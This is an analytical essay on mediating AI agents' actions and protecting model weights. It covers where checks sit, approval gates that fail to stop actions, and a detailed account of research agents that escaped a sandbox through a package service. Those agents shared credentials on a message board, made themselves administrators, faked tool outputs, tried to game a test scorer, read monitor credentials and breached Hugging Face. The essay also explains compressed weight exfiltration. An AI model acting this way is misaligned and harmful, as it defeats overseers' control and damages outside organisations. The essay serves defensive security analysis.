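Several proposals would give outsiders more information. Maheshwari and colleagues want a lab to write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that the deployment is safe. They offer one format for the internal-use reports required by laws in California and New York and by the EU's code of practice. Labs would share evidence about insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence.

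Stix and colleagues propose that labs share a system card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, with selected staff and government agencies before internal use begins. They also propose tiers of staff access based on need, a board to oversee internal deployment decisions, and a separate team to enforce the rules through technical monitoring.

Charnock and colleagues are more specific about what to disclose. Their example questions include:

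- how internal models relate to the public ones
- how long they work without human direction
- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews
- roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are
- whether the lab has tried to make a model fool its monitors.

Labs may object that the answers would help competitors, or teach attackers and models how to evade the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors. They concede that this can't fully protect a lab's reputation if the regulator dislikes what it reads, but that risk seems acceptable.

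They also ask which safeguards a lab has on its internal models, but their example questions don't cover how much of the traffic passes through each one. A lab that monitored 0.02 per cent of its internal requests could truthfully answer that it had monitoring. A more useful disclosure would list every internal route to a model, with the share of requests that pass each check and the number of people who can turn the check off. Anthropic's published sampling rates are a good start, but they don't show how much use never reaches the monitors, and the script on the cluster would not appear in them.

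## Agent scaffolds and sandboxes

A language model only produces text. The engineer's nightly script can fix bugs because an agent scaffold turns some of the model's text into action, in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as "read a file" or "run a command".
2. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs.
3. The scaffold recognises the tool call and runs the tool.
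4. The scaffold adds the tool's output to the conversation and sends it back to the model, which writes another tool call or finishes.

Many scaffolds and tools now exchange these calls in a shared format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024.

The model's text becomes action at step 3, so a check has to come before that step. The check treats the model as a subject, as Anderson's monitor treated a user's program. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) compares tool calls to system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it needs a file or a network connection. The operating system checks each one against the program's permissions.

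*Ring-0 by Default* found that whatever the model writes runs, by default, with the full authority of the person who started the agent. The paper looked in agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks. It found close equivalents for 11 and nothing for 65. Most of the missing mechanisms are protections, such as resource limits and audit records that the audited program can't change. Most of these verdicts come from reading documentation and source code, but experiments on 25 of the mechanisms changed only two verdicts.

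### Where a check can sit

A lab can put a check in five places, and each has its own blind spot:

| Place | What the check can use | What can avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | everything the model reads | a model that ignores the rule, or other text that overrides it |
| Scaffold | each tool call and the conversation around it | code running with the same permissions as the check |
| Tool proxy | the name and inputs of each call sent through it | another tool with the same effect |
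| Operating system | files, processes and connections | misuse of permitted ones, or a flaw in the system |
| Network | destinations and volume of traffic | a permitted service that passes requests on |

*Ring-0 by Default* argues that a rule in the prompt meets none of Anderson's three requirements. A check in the scaffold is an improvement only if the agent can't reach it. Son points out that many safety tools are libraries that run inside the agent's process. Code in that process can skip the library, replace it or change its result without exploiting a vulnerability.

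*Ring-0 by Default* shows how a check on one tool fails when another tool can do the same job. It tested three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, with the same model behind each. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even with approval prompts turned off. Its shell, a tool that runs any command, had no such limit in that mode. In all five runs with a live model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had blocked it. An agent can do this without ill intent, just by trying another tool when the first one fails.

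Checks in the operating system or the network are harder to avoid because they cover every tool, but they have less information about what the user wanted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send one approved summary to Alice. The system issues the agent a credential that permits sending mail but doesn't limit the content or the recipient. The mail service checks that credential correctly, and would still let the agent send anything to Bob.

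Zhou and Zhang also explain why complete mediation is harder for agents than for ordinary programs. One tool call can affect other tools, other agents and outside services, and a check on the first call may cover none of these effects. Limits can fail in the same way. If a user permits one purchase and the agent passes the job to two helpers that may each buy one item, the helpers can buy two items without either exceeding its limit.

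Another model can check an agent's actions, as in Anthropic's internal monitoring. When *Ring-0 by Default* made the reviewing models in Claude Code and Codex CLI fail in five ways, both products blocked the action every time, which is the right default. But both reviewers read text the agent had written, and Codex CLI stored its reviewer's verdict in a file the agent could change. The paper did not test whether an agent could persuade a reviewer to approve a harmful action.

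### When "stop" doesn't stop

Many scaffolds ask a person to approve risky actions. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks to see whether pausing, cancelling or timing out an agent actually stops it.

In all five frameworks that offer approval before an action, a second action from the same step could go ahead while the first waits for approval. For example, an agent might ask for permission to delete a customer's account and, in the same step, email the customer to say that the account is gone. The reviewer would expect both actions to wait, but the email could be sent during the pause, and rejecting the deletion would not recall the email.

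Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one of the frameworks, LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran while the workflow was paused for approval, while none of the 694 scheduled after the request did. When live models planned the steps, an action ran during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, on tasks Khan had written to make this possible. On more natural customer service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the problem did not appear unless malicious text prompted the model to combine them.

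Cancelling a run was also unreliable. In several frameworks, a tool finished its work after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. *Ring-0 by Default* found that Claude Code likewise reported a task as stopped while its process kept running. A lab should therefore check that the processes have ended before it says it has stopped a run.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that must approve every action before it takes effect. The gate holds actions during a pause and drops them after a rejection. It blocked every violation Khan had measured and added about a millisecond per change. Khan also mathematically verified a model of the gate's core, but states that the guarantee depends on every action passing through the gate. The operating system can enforce this for network traffic, but shared files and other local channels need separate restrictions.

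### From 123 paths to 59

Son tried to enforce that condition in a whole operating system, Anima OS. Its kernel (the privileged core) checks agents' tool calls, and the agents run in a sandbox that can't reach the kernel's memory. If the model that judges the calls is unavailable, the kernel refuses all of them.

The first version of the paper claimed that there were 123 paths from agents to the system and that the kernel mediated all of them. For the July 2026 version, Son rebuilt the program that lists the paths. It counted 59, of which the kernel mediated 43, and Son withdrew the earlier claim. The new count breaks down as follows:

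| Type of path | Total | Checked | No check needed | Unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functions available inside the sandbox | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Ten paths need no check because they only read harmless information or touch nothing protected. Another six have no checks yet, but Son plans to add them. These six let a program store and retrieve data, fetch content, and send and receive messages.

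The kernel checks 43 of the 49 paths that need it, or 88 per cent. An attacker who can reach any of the other six can still avoid the check. The corrected count is much more useful than the original claim, though, because it shows which six paths are unchecked. Few companies have published anything comparable.

Even the new list covers only the calls that Son designed agents to make, not flaws in the kernel or in the software that confines the agents. The kernel alone has about 194,000 lines of code, close to the number of instructions that Anderson's panel considered too many to analyse in GCOS III.

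A check can also run and still misjudge the call. On 101 test calls that Son wrote and labelled, the full set of checks caught 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the model that judges each call, the remaining checks caught only 10 of the dangerous calls.

### The package service

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what follows comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

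OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do.

The sandboxes had no direct internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran JFrog's package service, Artifactory, inside its research environment. Agents requested packages from Artifactory instead of contacting public sites. The service was supposed to be a narrow, controlled way out of the sandbox.

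| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note in the package service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the service, and an OpenAI team notices some of this around the same time |
| 26 June | Agents make themselves administrators of the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the run continue |
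| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI discovers the takeover |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets an alert about its own systems and starts stopping the runs |
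| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Agents left the first notes without hacking anything, because OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login to the package service, and that login let them store files as well as fetch packages. Any agent with the login could find a message left by another. The notes grew into a message board where agents asked for help and later exchanged commands and stolen credentials. On 26 June, agents combined the shared login with a flaw in the service to get administrator rights.

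The next day, the monitoring tool sent an accurate alert that one machine was probing others on the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI does not explain their reasoning, but because the run was a hacking test, they may have thought the activity was part of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this alert among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

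Stopping that one run might not have prevented the breach, which came two weeks later through a different flaw. By then the research model had also trained in an environment with a working message board and a way onto the internet. Treating the alert as a containment failure, and keeping all such evaluations closed until someone understood it, would have been much more likely to prevent the breach.

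OpenAI had a second opportunity on 5 July, when responders found an unauthorised administrator account and software that the agents had installed in the service. They took the service offline, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the known flaws. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how important the message board was. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within about a day the agents were back on the internet. Soon afterwards they had a new message board, this time with messages stored in folder names.

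### The breach at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, reconstructed what the agents did next. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

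Most of the agents were trying to cheat on the test. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the answers without doing the hacking. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers they hadn't earned. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

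They got in with credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, together with flaws in the company's own systems. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to administering parts of several clusters (groups of linked servers). According to OpenAI, the agents:

- ran their own code on 41 production workers, the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's users
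- gained full control of at least one production machine
- obtained production credentials and some internal data
- downloaded four private code repositories
- changed one private repository, though the change never reached the live service.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew of OpenAI's involvement. It reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI's later account describes a more serious incident but does not contradict that.

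Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack only after it ended, by investigating a different one. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, unusual identity-related requests linked to the package service triggered an alert inside OpenAI. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that raised the alert. They also got out of the package service's container (a form of isolation) and took full control of the machine beneath it.

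### Which requirement failed, and when

The package service was a mediator because it was supposed to let only packages through. It failed all three of Anderson's requirements, at different times.

The "always invoked" requirement was the first to fail. Nothing checked whether agents were using the service to talk to one another, so the message board that started in May completely bypassed the isolation between sandboxes. The shared login made this worse because the service couldn't use it to tell agents apart. Son's kernel still leaves some functions unchecked, including storing data and passing messages.

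The clearest evidence about internet access comes from an incident on 9 July. An agent that had taken full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then sent its request through the package service and got out. The controls covered the sandbox's own connections but not what the package service did on the sandbox's behalf, so the service itself was the only mediator on that route.

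A second route in May was a controlled web cache that some research workloads had permission to browse through. On 26 May, agents used the cache and exposed logins to set up a relay on Hugging Face, through which they could reach other sites. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack. The May incident resembles the UK institute's case, in which agents used internet access that someone had approved for another purpose.

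The service confining the agents failed the "tamperproof" requirement on 26 June, when the agents became its administrators. The accounts and software that responders found on 5 July are direct evidence of this. The rebuilt service failed the requirement again on 13 July, when agents stole the key it used to sign its credentials. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and also made themselves administrators. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

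The service probably never met the "verifiable" requirement either, though the evidence is less direct. Artifactory is a large commercial product that handles many kinds of package and accepts plug-ins. Willison (2026) noted that a later release credits OpenAI with finding eight flaws. The repair in early July closed the flaws OpenAI knew about, but OpenAI had no way of knowing how many remained. Anderson's panel had the same difficulty with operating systems that people kept breaking into and patching. A fixed, read-only collection of approved packages, with no ability to fetch new ones, would have been far easier to analyse. However, it would have frustrated researchers whenever a package they needed was missing.

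The transcripts were also partly vulnerable. METR found that agents had faked some tool outputs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, by making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The fakes were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI means only that agents couldn't rewrite logs afterwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) confirms that agents altered some logs they could reach but not the ones the transcripts came from, though those logs could still contain outputs the agents had faked.

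Outsiders have checked only part of this history. METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach or the response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings. But what is known about the events of May and June, including the alert, comes mainly from OpenAI's own account. That account is probably accurate on the main points, since it is so unflattering to OpenAI.

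### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack systems outside its task when it ran with the scaffold and system prompt that customers get. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than one per cent of that seen with the lighter prompts used for research. OpenAI's report attributes the drop to the scaffold of Codex, its coding agent, in one place and to ChatGPT's scaffold in another.

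A reduction of that size suggests that ordinary customers were much safer than the incident might imply. Customer deployments also have classifiers that would have flagged the ExploitGym work. Codex has an optional "auto-review" mode, in which another model examines risky tool calls before they run. OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

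The research runs used none of these protections. Tests of maximum capability deliberately leave the classifiers off, and a model in training has to work in many different scaffolds. Some of the behaviour also came from training. OpenAI found that models had sometimes earned rewards after probing or exploiting their environment, and such cases became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

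OpenAI could easily add an instruction to stay within bounds to its research prompts, much as Anthropic now asks its evaluators to do. That shouldn't stop a model from showing how well it can hack the intended target. But the instruction would still be text that the model may ignore, and a lower rate helps less when a lab runs many agents. Imagine 10,000 agents, each with a 5 per cent chance of attacking something outside its task. On average, 500 would do so. If a better prompt cuts the chance a hundredfold, to 0.05 per cent, the average falls to five. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one attacks is still

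1 − 0.9995¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

When agents share a message board, one agent may be enough to spread a means of access to all of them. On 10 July, a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym from running and removed the package service from the research environment. It also shut down the research model and locked away its checkpoints. Its longer-term plan consists of containment, monitoring, training and incident response.

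OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access. A transitive path runs through another service, as the agents' path did. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set around the whole cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, and adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network limits. If OpenAI applies these measures everywhere, they address all three of the package service's failures.

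OpenAI is extending a monitoring system that reads models' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is a test on a known case, so it is weak evidence of how well the system will catch future breaches.

The new response rule may be the most useful change. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would have required a reason to let the 27 June run continue, which it did because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools to halt a whole class of evaluations at once and to end a run automatically if nobody answers the page. Given Khan's results, it should test that those tools also end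 the underlying processes.

OpenAI argues that labs should never assume any one control is fully robust. If several independent controls guard the same boundary, agents have to defeat all of them, and other controls can detect the attempt. The company adds that checking the controls once isn't enough, since several small changes that each look harmless can make a secure environment insecure. It wants its own models to attack the research environment regularly and report what they find, which should uncover many flaws.

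The argument for several controls is sound, but the incident shows that a lab can easily have several that aren't independent. The virtual machine and the network controls were two real barriers, but agents could get around the second through the package service. The monitoring tool was a third, but once inside, agents read secrets that included the credentials for its sensors. Two controls are independent only if taking over one doesn't help an agent get past the other. In practice, they would need separate code, administrators and credentials, and no shared service that could carry traffic past both. That costs more than buying a second product and running it from the same account.

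OpenAI kept finding problems after August. In mid-September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. If there were 20,000 incidents and one in ten needed the full 30 minutes of review, staff would spend 1,000 hours on those reviews. The rule to pause when in doubt will be hardest to follow when most alerts turn out to be false.

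## Copies of the weights

Someone who copies a model's weights to their own machine can run the model without the lab's filters, logs or account checks. The lab can't see what they ask, cut them off, or later add a safeguard like the new classifier Anthropic added for Fable 5.

Running a copy costs very little compared with training the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that a thief could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND wrote that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably once, or arguably twice, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023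 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

### Where the copies are

A lab ends up with many copies of a model, for ordinary reasons, and it doesn't control all of them:

| Copy | Why it exists | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training checkpoint | lets a training run resume or go back | the lab's research teams |
| Serving replica | lets many servers answer at once | the lab, or the cloud host that runs the servers |
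| Compressed version | costs less to run | whoever serves the model |
| Distilled model | gives a smaller model some of the same abilities | the team that trained it |
| Backup | survives a failed disk or an attack | infrastructure staff at the lab or host |
| Copy in another cloud region | serves distant customers or satisfies local rules | usually the cloud host |
| Copy on a government's or customer's own machines | works on a closed network | the organisation that owns the machines |

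Old checkpoints let a lab undo training that has gone wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during training, so it discarded three days of work and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Any checkpoints saved in those three days would hold a version of the model that Anthropic had decided not to use, and it would have to guard or delete them like any other checkpoint.

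Compressed versions are common because they are cheaper to run. Brown, Rivera and colleagues point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that companies often serve models at half or a quarter of their full size. A distilled model has new weights, so it is not strictly a copy, but it may keep the abilities that made the original dangerous.

Cloud hosts make the list harder to complete. OpenAI, for example, would need Microsoft's records to list every fine-tuned copy that Microsoft's customers have made. Anthropic is moving partly away from cloud hosts by building its own data centres, and has added their physical security to the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

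RAND treats a model that another organisation runs on its own premises as a separate environment to protect. A classified government network is probably the hardest case for a lab, because the isolation that keeps spies out also prevents monitoring data from reaching the lab. The government would have to do all the mediation itself.

Some copies may be on machines that fit none of these rows. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, but expected labs to move the weights into data centres.

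### Locking down the research model

In July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had to find every copy of the research model that had done most of the damage, and of its close relatives. OpenAI gives this sequence:

- **By 23 July:** staff reported that all workloads using this family of models had stopped and that the weights were under lock.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model, and did the same for models derived from it.
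- **29 July:** OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family, with little traffic, and shut it down.

OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original research locations, and began re-encrypting the checkpoints under new keys.

For six days, OpenAI had a report that everything had stopped while one checkpoint was still available. OpenAI does not explain how it found the checkpoint or who had been using it. The low traffic is probably why the first search missed it, since a search for active workloads finds the busy ones first. A search of every disk for weight files would have found it even if nobody had used it for a month.

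The new keys were a sensible precaution because on 19 July agents had obtained credentials for the service where OpenAI keeps its secrets. Once OpenAI has finished, an old key won't open the files in storage, but it would still open any encrypted copy taken earlier. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any theft of weights.

Mediation therefore depends on a complete inventory. If a lab has 1,000 copies and lists 990, a thief needs only one of the ten it missed. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as a separate attack route, and warns that a thief can use one even when the lab's security is otherwise comprehensive. It also considers many other protections impossible unless the copies are first gathered onto a few monitored systems.

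Encryption can help keep the inventory complete. If a lab's training software can save checkpoints only in encrypted form, each with a key from a central service, the service's records will list every checkpoint, including forgotten ones. The lab can also disable a copy without knowing where it is by destroying its key. This approach fails if someone can save the weights unencrypted, and destroying a key doesn't stop a server that has already loaded the weights.

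### Keeping copies inside

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted the weights could not be secure unless the lab cut the number drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A lab can resolve part of this disagreement by separating permission to run a model from the ability to copy it. Most staff need only the model's answers, so they can use an interface that runs the model without letting them read the weight files.

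Programs need access too, and an attacker can take over a program's account as easily as a person's. Anthropic included automated accounts when it cut the number of accounts with standing access in 2026.

Requiring a second person's approval stops an employee from taking the weights using only their own permissions. By May 2025, Anthropic required this approval for access to weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. The requirement protects less against an attacker who takes over the system that grants permissions, as OpenAI's agents did when they made themselves administrators of the package service.

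Encryption makes a stolen disk or backup useless without the key. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run them, so an attacker who controls the server can usually read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as the next step. It uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and can release keys only to approved software. The technology was not ready for production use in 2024.

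If an attacker reaches the weights, the lab can still try to stop them from taking a copy out. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. OpenAI is limiting its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations, and monitors approved connections for signs of theft, including unusual volumes of data. An approved destination can still give access to the wider internet. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service they had permission to use.

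### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

The last protection relies on the size of the weights. A frontier model can take up terabytes, while a written answer takes up a few thousand bytes. A lab can limit how fast data leaves the building so that answers still get out easily but copying out the weights would take a very long time. Anthropic had a preliminary version of these limits in May 2025.

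The time is the size of the weights divided by the rate. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, so at one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) a second, it takes

10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

Copying a terabyte of model weights at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, which leaves a security team very little time to notice and respond. At a rate slow enough for the copy to take more than a week, the team has that long to act.

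Compression weakens this defence because a thief can shrink the weights before sending them. The thief doesn't need the compressed model to run well, only to be able to restore it later. Brown and colleagues found that this allows compression of 16 to 100 times, which could cut the time for a theft from months to days:

| Outbound limit | Full terabyte | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
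| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 72 days | 11.6 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 17 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 1 minute | 10 seconds |

Their clearest result, 16-fold compression with little loss of ability, came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. They have some evidence that larger models compress even better. A lab that bases its limit on the full size of the weights is therefore probably allowing them to be stolen much faster than it thinks.

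A lab can't set the limit very low, because customers' answers have to leave through the same connection. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. That averages 11.6 megabytes a second, so a limit of one megabyte a second would block more than 90 per cent of the traffic. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and a heavy burden on legitimate users.

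The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) suggests ways to reduce the bandwidth a lab needs. A lab can put systems that exchange a lot of data with the model in the same protected area as the model. It can also remove the model's reasoning from answers before they leave, or send out only a summary of results. Hardware then enforces the bandwidth limit, which still holds if the monitoring fails.

A thief who controls a server on a busy public service could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, and a limit on outgoing data that is high enough for the answers would let these pieces through too. To detect this, Rinberg and colleagues use a separate, trusted server to recompute what the model should have written and flag differences. In their tests on published models with up to 30 billion parameters, this left less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic available for hiding data.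 At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from the service described above would take over 200 days instead of about one. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it was running a prototype on live traffic to check whether outputs come from a particular set of weights.

The 200 days assume that the thief sends the whole terabyte. With 16-fold compression the theft takes about 12.5 days, and with 100-fold compression about two. If the lab has a 1 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is

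0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 without compression, and 0.99¹²·⁵ ≈ 0.88 with 16-fold compression.

The check is still worth having, because without it the compressed theft would take an hour and a half.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a theft lasting months or years may not be worth the trouble, since the model could be out of date by the end. That is a good argument about competitors but a weaker one about weapons, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a better model comes out.

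Brown and colleagues also tested defences built into the weights and preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern that helps identify a stolen model. The watermark is cheap and might deter a company that wants to sell the model, but it helps only after the theft.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report is the origin of the scale that labs and their critics now use for weight security. It interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that each should stop:

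| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | amateurs | access controls and a log |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets | weights only on servers, with copies monitored |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | most operations by leading state-backed groups | hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
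| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged that no lab could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It also warned that its lists were not a compliance standard, so a lab can't prove it has reached a level by ticking off the measures.

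Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but it belongs to Anthropic's own scale. The ASL-3 protections for weights mainly target non-state attackers. In May 2025, the month it first applied them, Anthropic narrowed their scope. They had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so ASL-3 was weaker on this point.

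The policy has since become stricter. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version requires protection against insiders. It also recommends that the whole industry protect weights against everyone, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4.

Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry, but the public version of its own roadmap doesn't claim any RAND level. In it, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, and says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

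In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which RAND requires for SL5, would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they slowed work, and planned to run some inference in isolation soon. The prototypes did not include matching physical security.

Outsiders have little evidence of how well labs protect their weights. The speaker in *Security* said the labs' security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and could only estimate them. Anthropic's published controls include some that RAND lists at SL3 and SL4, such as approval by several people and limits on outbound data. But a list of controls can't show whether they would stop the attackers those levels describe.

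### The Cathedral break-in

A break-in reported in October 2026 provides some evidence. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic under a programme that rewards people for finding flaws. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) relays the Washington Post's account of the startup's draft report. According to that account, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software, and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

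Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said they had not reached its weights, source code or users' conversations, and had earlier tried for several days to break into its own software and failed. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

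The two companies dispute much of this. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it had done. If Cathedral held something back, the evidence that the weights were safe comes mainly from Anthropic's own records. But Cathedral had strong reason to publicize reaching the weights, and neither account suggests it claimed to have done so. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said many companies struggle with the risks of outside software but that Anthropic could have handled them better.

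The break-in suggests that Anthropic keeps its weights well separated from its office systems, as a lab should. It is much weaker evidence of how well the weights would withstand an attacker with more time and no rules to follow. A same-day response would interrupt a theft that takes 11.6 days but would come far too late to stop one that takes 17 minutes.

The Slack messages that the researchers did reach may also matter. According to 凤凰网, they included discussions of advanced AI models. In a later report on protecting the techniques behind AI progress, RAND noted that a lab can gather its weights in one place and secure them, while technical insights spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Office systems can also help an attacker learn who has access to the weights and whom to impersonate or bribe.

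An insider would have fewer barriers to get past before reaching the weights. Yildirim reports that a former OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room, and that the FBI was exploring whether the engineer had been trying to steal information for the Saudi government. Although the accusation doesn't concern weights, it describes the kind of insider that Anthropic excluded from its standard in 2025.

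### Publishing the weights

Some developers choose to give up mediation by letting anyone download a model's weights. They can still run filters on their own service, but nobody has to use it. RAND left such models out of its study because securing any particular copy is pointless once the weights are public.

There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. Outside researchers can study the model directly, including to learn how to protect weights. Brown and colleagues and Rinberg and colleagues both ran their experiments on published models, and most of these researchers could not have done the same work on a lab's private model. A hospital or bank can run a published model on its own machines without letting a lab or cloud host keep its prompts for 30 days. Customers can also adapt the model to their own work without depending on which methods a lab still offers.

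Publishing the weights also protects users from losing the model. Fable 5's customers lost access within hours of a government order, and OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service on its own schedule. Nobody can cut off people who have the files in this way. Supporters of open models also worry about a few companies deciding who may use AI and for what, and complete mediation would strengthen that power.

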